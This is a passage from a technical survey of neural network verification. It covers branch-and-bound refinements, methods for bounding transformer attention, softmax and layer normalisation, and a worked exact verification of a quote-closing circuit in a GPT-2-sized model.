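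| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 122 → 85 | 16.0 → 13.3 | 12.8 → 37.7 |
| Marabou, text classifiers | 242 → 266 | 238 → 235 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 42.5 → 25.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 | 95 → 97 | 35 → 33 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 26 → 22 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the time fell by only 10%. The graphics processor handles subproblems in large batches, so each one probably takes too little time for the saving to matter much. The higher mean time for MNIST may not reflect a slowdown, because the second mean includes 35 more certificates, presumably for harder queries. On the text classifiers, Marabou gained 24 certificates but found 21 fewer counterexamples, so it solved three more queries overall. Davis and Wu attribute the lost counterexamples to chance, because the new facts change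 the order in which the search visits the cases.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Many tasks require a verifier to answer a series of similar queries. To find a certified radius, for instance, a program tries one ε after another and narrows the interval containing the radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that conflicts learned in an old query remain valid in a new one if both queries concern the same network and the new query's sets of inputs and forbidden outputs each lie within those of the old query. Any counterexample to the new query would then also be a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of branches that the old query ruled out stays ruled out.

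In the running example, the query at ε = 0.45 shows that no counterexample has the second neuron inactive. This conflict also holds at ε = 0.3, but not at ε = 1, where the perturbation set includes the input (0, 0), at which the two scores tie. A search over radii can therefore reuse conflicts from larger values of ε at smaller ones, but not the reverse.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested reuse in Marabou on three tasks. In one, they computed robustness radii for 1,000 MNIST images on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Reuse cut the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of finished images from 160 to 185. Both versions left more than 800 images unfinished.

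For a spacecraft docking controller, they verified a second network meant to prove that the controller works safely. When a query timed out, the program halved the input region and passed the learned conflicts on to both halves. Reusing the conflicts cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. These means exclude 189 of the 680 queries, which Marabou solved before any halving, so they had no conflicts to reuse. Each of those queries took at most five seconds, so including them would lower the speedup only from 1.92 to about 1.88.

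The exclusions were more serious in the last task, which looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could use, and the reported results cover only those 70. Even on these images, reusing conflicts barely changed the mean set size, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the version with reuse tended to find smaller sets sooner.

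### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also halve the range of an input coordinate. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds everywhere in the network, and the method needs no branch constraints. In the running example at ε = 0.45, halving the range of x₂ is enough. In the lower half the second neuron is always active, and in the upper half the linear bound is about 0.73. Halving the range of x₁ is less effective, because the half with x₁ below 1 has a bound of −0.03 and the verifier must split again.

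Input splitting can fail where a single neuron split succeeds. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes a two-neuron network that computes the larger of x and y, each between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. However small the boxes become, the one that touches the corner (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line x = y, and its linear bound stays slightly above 1. Splitting the neuron that computes y − x makes the output y in one case and x in the other, and both are at most 1. The example is extreme because the true maximum equals the limit, so any looseness in the bound makes the proof fail.

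Hjort and Rezine combine the two approaches in a tool called DCut, which cuts the input region along a sloping plane where a chosen neuron changes branch. They compared it with ReluVal, which halves one coordinate at a time, on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of instances, including one where it proved 64 subproblems, compared with ReluVal's 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of instances, because it solves linear programs to find each new region, while ReluVal's splits take almost no computation.

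### Splitting the difference between two runs

The earlier global bound for the running example let the margin fall by up to 3δ between two runs whose inputs differ by at most δ, but the true worst case is 2δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the sign of Δz, the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs.

Three cases cover the example:

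- If Δz₂ ≤ 0, the second score cannot rise. The first can fall by at most 2δ, so the margin falls by at most 2δ.
- If Δz₂ ≥ 0 and Δz₁ ≥ 0, the first score cannot fall and the second can rise by at most 2δ.
- If Δz₂ ≥ 0 and Δz₁ ≤ 0, the change in the margin is at least Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 2Δx₂, which is at least −2δ.

The bound is now exact. At (1, 0.5), the global certificate improves from perturbations below 1/3 to perturbations below 1/2.

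The method is not complete in general, because the sign of Δz does not determine how much of the change passes through the ReLU. The bound can therefore still be too loose after every sign is fixed. Fixing every neuron's branch in both runs would instead make the problem linear.

Fukuda and colleagues tested their tool, SABRE, on 817 queries. Every method in the table starts from the same relaxation, and its count is the number of additional queries it proved by splitting.

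| Networks | Queries | Neurons, usual score | Neurons, two-run score | Differences, two-run score | Differences, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 230 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 23 | 27 | 54 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 28 | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 24 | 23 | 33 | 9 |

For collision avoidance, even random splits on differences proved far more cases than carefully chosen splits on neurons, so splitting on differences rather than neurons clearly mattered most. The mean number of subproblems fell from 134 with the usual neuron score to 83 with SABRE, and mean time fell from 88% of the time limit to 34%. For traffic signs, random splits on differences did much worse than chosen splits on neurons, so SABRE's advantage there depends on its selection rule.

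The CIFAR-10 result also depends on the distance between the two inputs. At 1/256, splitting neurons proved 16 queries, while splitting differences, as SABRE does, proved 5. At 3/256, the figures were 4 and 8. Testing only one of these distances would have given a misleading picture of SABRE. Combining both kinds of split is an obvious next step, but SABRE does not yet do so.

### Choosing which neuron to split

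A poor split near the top of the tree means repeating the same work in every case below it. A common rule, BaBSR, uses the existing linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds for both cases of each candidate. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels of splits, but only near the top of the tree, where a good choice has the most effect.

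One splitting rule used in Marabou favours splits that make many other neurons stable in both cases. If *a* neurons become stable in one case and *b* in the other, the split's score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while a split that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8.

Trial splits also produce facts that the verifier can keep. If a neuron's input is positive in both cases of another neuron's split, it is positive everywhere. This holds even if splitting loosens the bounds, because a looser bound is still valid, and so is the weaker of two valid bounds. Davis and colleagues did not initially use this inference in α,β-CROWN because they thought the method's adjustable slopes, which can loosen bounds after a split, would make it unsound. Davis and Wu later proved the inference sound for any sound bounding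 method and used it in α,β-CROWN.

Lookahead's benefit varied widely. On 235 queries about broad regions defined by activation patterns, it raised the number Marabou solved from 30 to 47 with BaBSR and from 19 to 24 with Marabou's other branching rule. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, Marabou solved 12 more with the other rule and no more with BaBSR. On four MNIST networks, the change ranged from three fewer queries solved to 11 more. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the mean time on each of the six networks by 4% to 22% compared with FSB, but solved only two more queries in total.

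The gain from lookahead also depends on query difficulty. One easy query took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 with it, while a hard one took 538 seconds without it and 66 with it. A benchmark full of easy queries would therefore make lookahead seem harmful.

Tuning may also explain some of the 47 solved queries. Davis and colleagues set a depth parameter to 5 in the main experiment and also tested other values. Settings of 1, 4, 6 and 8 each solved 36 queries, and 10 solved 45. All of these beat the 30 solved without lookahead, so the technique helps on this benchmark. But nothing in its design explains why 5 should do so much better than 4 or 6, and the difference might not appear on a fresh set of queries.

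### Skipping levels of the tree

Along a path from the top of the tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes the bound after every split. BMiner, a tool by Ren and colleagues, instead splits several neurons at once and looks for the point where the bound changes sign, much as one searches a sorted list. One version doubles the number of splits each time, and another predicts the sign change from how fast the bound has been rising. After finding that point, BMiner still has to prove all the side cases it skipped, so that the certificate covers the same inputs as ordinary branch and bound.

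The bound sometimes falls because α,β-CROWN re-tunes its slopes in each subproblem. It never fell on 72% of paths in the four-layer MNIST network, and on at least 97% in each of the other four networks. A fall can slow verification but cannot make the result unsound.

BMiner and α,β-CROWN were each run on 100 queries for each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On average, the predicting version of BMiner took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, and the doubling version took about 4% less. On individual queries, the predicting version ranged from 45% faster to 17% slower. It also certified 373 queries, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. Its advantage came from long paths, because there was little to skip where most paths were short. In one query, on paths of 16 to 40 splits, it found the crossing after an average of 6.3 bound computations, compared with 11.2 for the doubling version.

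All these runs used an eight-core processor without a graphics card. α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from bounding many subproblems in parallel, while BMiner needs the result of each step along a path before it can choose the next. Ren and colleagues leave a version for graphics processors to future work, and that version could save less time even if it skipped as many subproblems.

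## Attention, softmax and normalisation

The methods so far apply to networks that alternate affine maps with functions of one number at a time. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, don't fit this pattern. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and its attention layers pass information between tokens. An attention head uses affine maps to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The score that one token gives another is the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

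wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Perturbing the tokens changes both the queries and the keys, so every attention score contains products of two perturbed quantities. Multiplying the perturbed attention weights by the perturbed values creates more of these products. Fixing the branches turns a ReLU network into an affine function, but these products remain nonlinear. Softmax adds exponentials and a division. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, a square root that also depends on the perturbation.

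### One product, worked by hand

Suppose one coordinate of a query is 1 + 0.1a and the matching coordinate of a key is 2 + 0.1b, with a and b between −1 and 1. Their product is

(1 + 0.1a)(2 + 0.1b) = 2 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.01ab.

A zonotope cannot include the term ab. It can keep a and b and replace ab with a new symbol between −1 and 1, which gives the range [1.69, 2.31]. The exact range is [1.71, 2.31], from 0.9 × 1.9 to 1.1 × 2.1. The relaxed lower bound is too low because it requires ab = −1 when a = b = −1, but ab is then 1.

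If the radius is r, at most 1, instead of 0.1, the relaxed lower end is 2 − 3r − r² and the exact one is 2 − 3r + r². The error is 2r², so doubling the radius quadruples it. The product's range is 6r wide, so the error is a small fraction of the range when r is small. But a transformer computes many products, and later layers can amplify the errors.

Linear bounds on a product xy follow from the ranges of its factors. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

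xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The other ends of the ranges give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) always uses the same lower bound and the same upper bound. This choice can be poor when one perturbation moves both factors. For example, if the key coordinate is 2 − 0.1a, the product never exceeds 2.09. The paper's upper bound gives 2.13, while the other upper bound gives exactly 2.09.

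Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The larger of two lower bounds A and B is A + ReLU(B − A), so any linear relaxation of a ReLU yields a linear bound on the product. One version of their verifier picks a bound by a simple rule, and a slower version tunes the ReLU's slopes, much as α-CROWN does. They report tighter results than Shi and colleagues on most of 1,400 queries about ten sentiment classifiers, but their verifier takes longer to run.

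### The first transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers. It bounds softmax one step at a time: the exponentials, their sum, its reciprocal and the product. This can lose the connection between numerator and denominator. If two scores each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the first weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Interval arithmetic on the numerator and denominator separately gives 0.41 to 0.61.

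The experiments used sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and perturbed the vector of one word. The table gives average ℓ₂ radii for ten sentences per dataset. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer, so the true radius cannot be larger.

| Data | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
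| Yelp reviews | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp reviews | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| Film reviews | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| Film reviews | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrank the certified radius, although the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changed. Shi and colleagues got these results only after making the network easier to certify by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. They left out large pretrained models, which they considered too hard to bound tightly.

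Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, counts both verifiers among those that pass linear bounds or zonotopes through the products and the softmax separately. None of these verifiers had a guarantee on how far its bound could be from the true worst case, so a weak result could come from either a loose bound or a fragile model.

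### Where the difficulty lies

Ataei studies how far the output of a single attention head can move in a chosen direction. Softmax is the easier part, because if the values are fixed and each score can vary freely within its own range, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case.

The problem is also tractable when the query is fixed, which happens when the perturbation leaves the reading token alone. Let hⱼ be the component of token j's value in the chosen direction. The output is a weighted average of these components, and it exceeds a number λ exactly when

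exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms one by one and adjust λ until the total is zero. The program can also handle word substitutions from a list by repeating this calculation for each candidate at the reading position.

When the query and a key both vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. The corners of the two boxes correspond to lists of plus and minus ones, and finding the pair of corners with the highest score can encode the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's range for heads whose score can vary by between 1.12 and 2.

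### A bound with a guaranteed error

For small perturbations, Ataei gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the radius. Like the semidefinite relaxations described earlier, it collects pairwise products in a matrix, including the products of attention weights with changes to the tokens. The bound therefore accounts for how a token's weight and value change together. The solver can impose the lower limit a ≥ exp(t) exactly, using a convex set called the exponential cone. For the upper limit, it uses the straight line between the endpoints of the curve. On an interval of width w, this line exceeds the curve by at most w²/8 times the exponential's largest value there, so this error is also quadratic.

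Ataei compared this conic bound with linear bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using five prompts. The table gives each bound's median excess over the worst case, as a percentage of the output's possible range. Radii are percentages of each token vector's length.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
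| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Perturbed | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Perturbed | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The reference is the exact worst case when queries are fixed, but only the worst output a search found when they are perturbed, so the excesses for perturbed queries may be overstated. The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 cases. CROWN's error also grew roughly with the square of the radius, although no theorem guarantees this, so the conic bound's practical advantage is a smaller constant factor.

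Tuning α-CROWN's slopes for up to 500 steps made almost no difference. Ataei attributes this to linear methods adding up the worst case of every operation, even when no single perturbation can cause them all. The variance inside layer normalisation is an extreme example. If a vector with d coordinates moves by at most ρ in Euclidean length, the squared changes contribute at most ρ²/d to the variance. Bounding each coordinate separately allows d − 1 times as much, or 767 times in GPT-2 small.

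On prompts with five tokens for the head to attend to, the conic bound took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 with a perturbed one, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. With 13 tokens and a perturbed query, the conic bound's median rose to 382 seconds. The bound also becomes looser as the radius grows. At a radius of 1%, across three reading positions, it came within 10% of the output's range in only 37% of cases. Splitting a score's range into two cases, as in branch and bound, recovers much of the lost tightness.

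In 230 of 60,154 instances in a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the numerical solver returned a maximum below a value that the relaxation could reach. Ataei therefore computes a separate bound that stays valid even when the solver's answer is slightly wrong.

This analysis covers one attention head, with perturbations that enter after layer normalisation. It bounds the head's contribution to the model but does not certify the model's decision.

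### Certifying where a head attends

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about the attention weights themselves. Researchers often describe a head by the token it attends to most on a few example inputs. The method checks whether the head still attends most to that token under every perturbation in a box. It can also bound the total weight on chosen tokens and how evenly the head spreads its attention.

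Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so score differences are enough to certify the most-attended token. The method represents values as polynomials in the perturbation, so it can keep terms such as ab. Suppose the query coordinate 1 + 0.1a is multiplied by two key coordinates, 2 + 0.1b and 1 + 0.1b. The difference between the products is 1 + 0.1a, which is at least 0.9, because the terms in b and ab cancel. A zonotope that replaces each ab with its own new symbol would give a lower bound of only 0.88.

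For the other two questions, the method uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. For example, three weights might lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so when the first is 0.5 the second cannot exceed 0.3.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified the most-attended token, and the percentage that survived attack.

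| Model and layer | ε | Polynomial method | CROWN | Intervals | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first layer | 0.02 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 90.9 |

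Only the first-layer results are certificates in the strict sense. To reach later layers, the method replaces the earlier ones with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate this allowance from sampled inputs and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, such as 2 for GPT-2's output. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also derive a proven allowance, but on a four-layer synthetic model the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven value. An allowance at least 75 times larger would probably eliminate most of the later-layer results.

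Certification rates differ between heads even in the first layer. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to repeated names. On 60 prompts at ε = 0.0005, the method certified one of them every time and the other in 1.7% of cases. The method's first-layer rates were close to the attack results, so loose bounds are unlikely to explain the whole difference. None of these results covers replacing a word, because an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

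### Changing the network instead

Developers can also replace softmax with sparsemax, which returns the list of non-negative weights adding up to 1 that is closest to the scores. For two scores, the first weight is (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. This is piecewise linear, so a solver can treat it like a ReLU with an extra branch. But attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes exact radii for sparsemax transformers with a mixed-integer solver that also accepts quadratic constraints. In its tests on lane departure warning, transformers were not always more robust than ordinary feed-forward networks.

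Batch normalisation would remove the division. It uses batch averages during training but fixed constants afterwards, so it can then be folded into the neighbouring affine maps. In language models, however, it performs worse than layer normalisation because its statistics differ between training and use.

Another option is to train with layer normalisation and remove it afterwards. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replace the standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens. The remaining steps are affine, so they can be folded into the adjacent linear layers. Removing every normalisation at once ruins the model, so they remove one at a time and fine-tune after each removal. Somani did the same with a GPT-2-sized model that already used sparsemax and LeakyReLU. The table gives the increase in prediction loss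 on held-out web text.

| Change | Increase in loss | What remains hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax to sparsemax | 0.063 | Products and layer normalisation |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU together | 0.063 | Products and layer normalisation |
| Layer normalisation to BandNorm | 0.184 | Products, softmax and the branches that BandNorm adds |
| Removal from Somani's sparsemax model | 0.009 | Products |
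| Removal from GPT-2 small | 0.067 | Products, softmax and the smooth activation |
| Removal from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.025 | Products, softmax and the smooth activation |

An increase of 0.063 means that the model gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. The figures for GPT-2 small and XL come from a stricter comparison, with a model that received the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. Longer fine-tuning did not close that gap.

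On the Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL's mean loss jumped from 2.4 to 130 after layer normalisation was removed, although the median barely changed. Baroni and colleagues traced the jump to a few sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. When they filtered out text containing tokens that did not appear in the fine-tuning data, the mean loss again rose by only 0.025.

Removing normalisation makes the last step before the scores affine, so the exact radius formula from folding applies to perturbations at that point. In Somani's small model, the encoding has about 66,000 constraints per connection without normalisation, compared with about 113,000 with BandNorm. A perturbation at the input still passes through the products. Somani avoids the query–key products in the GPT-2-sized circuit by replacing learned attention with a fixed program.

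### From single heads to whole models

Proofs that cover a transformer's whole computation, from perturbed word vectors to decision, exist mainly for small classifiers. Liu and colleagues' largest model is TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. General-purpose verifiers are also beginning to accept transformers. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams list transformers among the architectures their tools support.

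Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended the analysis to the next-token prediction of GPT-2 small, again with sampled allowances. At ε = 0.002, the predicted token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases. It stayed ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 cases, mainly because the bound on the remaining tokens was very conservative.

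## A worked case: a circuit of GPT-2 size, folded and encoded in full

Replacing queries and keys with a fixed rule for which tokens a head attends to removes the products that make attention hard to verify. Somani used such a rule to verify one small task in a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it.

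He verified a circuit, meaning a few of the model's components and the connections between them, with everything else set to zero. The circuit is a chain of three connections, or edges. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, feed the first MLP, a block of ordinary neurons with LeakyReLU activations. The MLP feeds one attention head, and the head's output determines the scores of the two quote marks.

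### From searching to building

In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani argues that researchers who study how networks compute their answers should aim for exact claims about limited sets of inputs. He compares this to software, where nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely.

A single exception refutes an exact claim, and this ruled out the small circuits that Somani first found in the trained model. He chose each circuit on one set of prompts, tested it on another set he had not yet looked at, and never reused a test set after seeing its results. Over three rounds with new prompts, small circuits were nearly always right but never exact beyond the prompts used to choose them. In the last round, the quote circuit missed one prompt. He found an exact circuit for a related task,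 choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, but it kept all 144 heads.

Small quote-closing circuits have been found in networks trained to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In one of them, a neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote and a second identifies its type. A later attention head then finds the quote and copies its type to where the string must close. Somani's circuit works in much the same way. It has three edges and theirs has nine, but the counts aren't comparable because an edge in the sparse model is a single non-zero weight, while one of Somani's edges carries everything that one component passes to another.

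Somani built his circuit from a model that already used sparsemax and LeakyReLU. He removed all 25 layer normalisations using Baroni and colleagues' method, which required 5,000 further training steps on about 1.3 billion tokens. He then replaced learned attention with a short program that uses only the identities and positions of the tokens. Such a program might select the most recent opening quote. The attention head still uses learned linear maps to read from the selected tokens and write the result, so for any one prompt its output is a linear function of what it reads.

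Finally, he calibrated the head by training those reading and writing maps. He froze every other parameter and recorded its hash, which would reveal any change.

Somani calibrates only the programmed head because of a failure in a model of about 8,000 parameters. When he installed programs there and fine-tuned the whole model, performance recovered, but the model had learned to solve the task without using the programs. He then trained the model so that switching off a program would hurt its performance, and the mechanism moved to a later head. Calibrating only the programmed head cannot create a new bypass, because with that head switched off, the trained maps have no effect and the model gives exactly the outputs it gave before calibration. The frozen part of the model may still contain an old bypass, which Somani measures separately.

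### The declared prompts and the four properties

The claims cover a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, which Somani calls the declared domain. The list combines the development and test prompts from the final search round. He used all of them to choose the program, calibrate the head and verify the circuit, so none were left to test how well the result generalises.

For each prompt, the circuit's decision is whichever of the two quote marks has the higher score. A short reference program defines the correct answer. The table gives the four properties and the results.

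| Property | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same answer | Holds throughout the list |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the answer on at least one prompt | 640 changed answers for each edge |
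| Robustness | No change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final internal vector alters the answer | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |

The first property could be checked without a solver by running the circuit on every prompt, as Somani acknowledges for the small model's finite tasks. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant differences, invariance then follows, because the circuit matches the reference program on both prompts in a pair.

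The 640 errors are exactly half the list, probably because the circuit is a chain. Cutting it at any point stops information about the opening mark from reaching the scores, so the circuit returns the same answer for every prompt. If half the prompts need a single quote and half a double one, that answer is wrong 640 times, whichever edge is missing. Edge necessity therefore confirms that the circuit has no second path to the scores. It doesn't rule out a different circuit with fewer edges, and the result could change if the deleted connection carried an average value instead of zero.

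### Robustness of the final vector

Robustness is the only one of the four properties that covers infinitely many cases. The perturbation η is added to the final vector, the last one before the scores. Let c be the difference between the output weights of the two quote marks. No activation follows the final vector, so the folded margin m + c·η is valid for perturbations of any size, and m/‖c‖₁ is the exact radius.

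The median radius among the 1,280 prompts is 0.0226 and the smallest is 0.01515. For the prompt with the smallest radius, a perturbation of about that size makes the two marks tie.

With only two candidates, the divisor ‖c‖₁ is the same for every prompt, so each prompt's radius is proportional to its margin. The weakest prompt's margin is therefore about two thirds of the median margin. A perturbation of 0.01 can remove at most 66% of the weakest margin and 44% of the median one.

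A perturbation of 0.01 can be large or small, depending on the vector it changes. If the perturbation acts on the two scores, after the ReLUs, in the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), the margin is 1 + η₁ − η₂, which reaches zero at a radius of 0.5. If both neurons' weights were ten times larger, the margin would be 10 and this radius would be 5. But the network would make the same decisions, and a change of 0.5 to its inputs would still produce a tie.

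In Somani's model, the constants that replaced the standard deviations in layer normalisation rise from about 0.031 in the early layers to 0.303 near the output. A perturbation of 0.01 is therefore about 3% of the typical spread of the coordinates near the output. This comparison is only approximate, because the constants describe the full model, while the circuit's final vector lacks the contributions of almost all the model's heads.

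### Folding one prompt at a time

The verifier handles each prompt separately, in four steps:

1. It looks up the token embeddings and runs the attention program. Both depend only on the prompt, so the attention weights become constants.
2. It computes the value entering each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction and records the sign certificate, which determines that neuron's branch.
3. It substitutes the chosen branches and multiplies through the remaining linear maps, which leaves one exact fraction for each quote mark's score.
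4. For robustness, it keeps η as a symbol in the last step, which leaves the affine margin above.

Converting the model to fractions loses no precision, because every floating-point number is already a fraction with a power of two as its denominator. For instance, the common 32-bit format stores a weight of 0.1 as 13,421,773/134,217,728. Arithmetic on such fractions is slower than ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but it never rounds.

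The remaining checks compare known numbers. For equivalence, the verifier compares the two scores. For invariance, it compares the decisions for paired prompts. For edge necessity, it deletes each edge in turn, folds the circuit again, and lists the prompts whose answer changes. For robustness, it compares each prompt's margin with 0.01 times the sum of absolute coefficients.

The full set of checks took 66.61 seconds. The one-time preparation of the circuit took 16.04 seconds, and folding the 1,280 prompts took 50.58 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds each (the parts add up to 66.62 because of rounding). The final comparisons took no measurable time. The solver had nothing to search because the substitutions had already removed every variable except the perturbation.

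### The same circuit with every variable kept

Somani also has an older, monolithic encoding of the circuit, with 9,216 branch constraints for a single prompt. Both encodings use exact fractions, so rounding cannot cause them to disagree.

| | Folded computation | Monolithic formulation |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the solver | Two exact scores, or one affine margin | All intermediate variables and 9,216 branch constraints |
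| Measured time | 66.61 s to verify all 1,280 prompts | About 494 s to build the system for one prompt |
| Prompts compared | 8 | The same 8 |
| Time to build all 1,280 | Included above | About 7.3 days, by multiplication |

The figure of 7.3 days was calculated from the time measured for one prompt, assuming that every prompt takes as long and that the program builds the systems one after another. Several computers working in parallel would finish sooner. The figure excludes the time for solving the systems, so the real gap between the two methods may be wider.

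Only one of the 2⁹²¹⁶ conceivable combinations of the 9,216 branch constraints is possible here, because the prompt determines the value entering every LeakyReLU and the perturbation enters the computation too late to change any of them. The 494 seconds were spent writing the system down, before any search could begin. Folding avoids that work by computing each intermediate value and discarding it once the next layer has used it.

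The two encodings gave identical results on eight prompts that Somani chose as anchors. This comparison tests whether the folding program substitutes correctly, but it would not detect an error shared by both encodings.

### A normalisation that blocked the proof

Folding worked less well on Somani's small model, where the perturbation passes through BandNorm before it reaches the scores. The model had two tasks, quote closing and bracket matching.

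BandNorm subtracts the mean from a vector and separates the positive coordinates from the negative ones. It then shrinks or raises the total of each group as needed to bring it into a fixed range. A new branch begins wherever a coordinate changes sign or a total crosses the edge of its range.

The verifier proved all four properties for both tasks on the first trained model, with a quote circuit of three edges, a bracket circuit of six and ε = 0.01. The retrained model described earlier had the same architecture but could not be certified, because branch boundaries left 64 of the 128 inputs for each task "unknown". None of the checks on that model found a changed decision.

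Somani suspects that the boundary lies close to one class of inputs, because random noise would be unlikely to affect exactly half of the inputs in both tasks. He has only one such model, so the pattern may not recur. A verifier that also checked the neighbouring regions across the boundaries, as GeoCert does, might well have reached a result for these inputs.

Removing BandNorm fixed the problem and cut the encoding to about 66,000 constraints per edge. A version without BandNorm and with programmed attention needed about 31,000. That figure comes from a newly extracted circuit with different connections, so the second reduction is less certain than the first.

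### A mismatch that came from rounding

The GPT-2-sized model had gone through a different kind of folding before it reached the verifier. After constants had replaced the standard deviations, Somani merged the remaining steps of each layer normalisation into the neighbouring linear layers. The merged model should compute exactly the same function as the original. When he ran both in BF16, a 16-bit number format, some of their internal values differed by amounts that looked too large for two versions of the same function.

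Merging layers changes the order of the arithmetic. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, floating-point addition can give different results when the order changes, because the computer rounds after each step. BF16 is particularly prone to this. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as the 32-bit format but stores only seven bits after the leading digit, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

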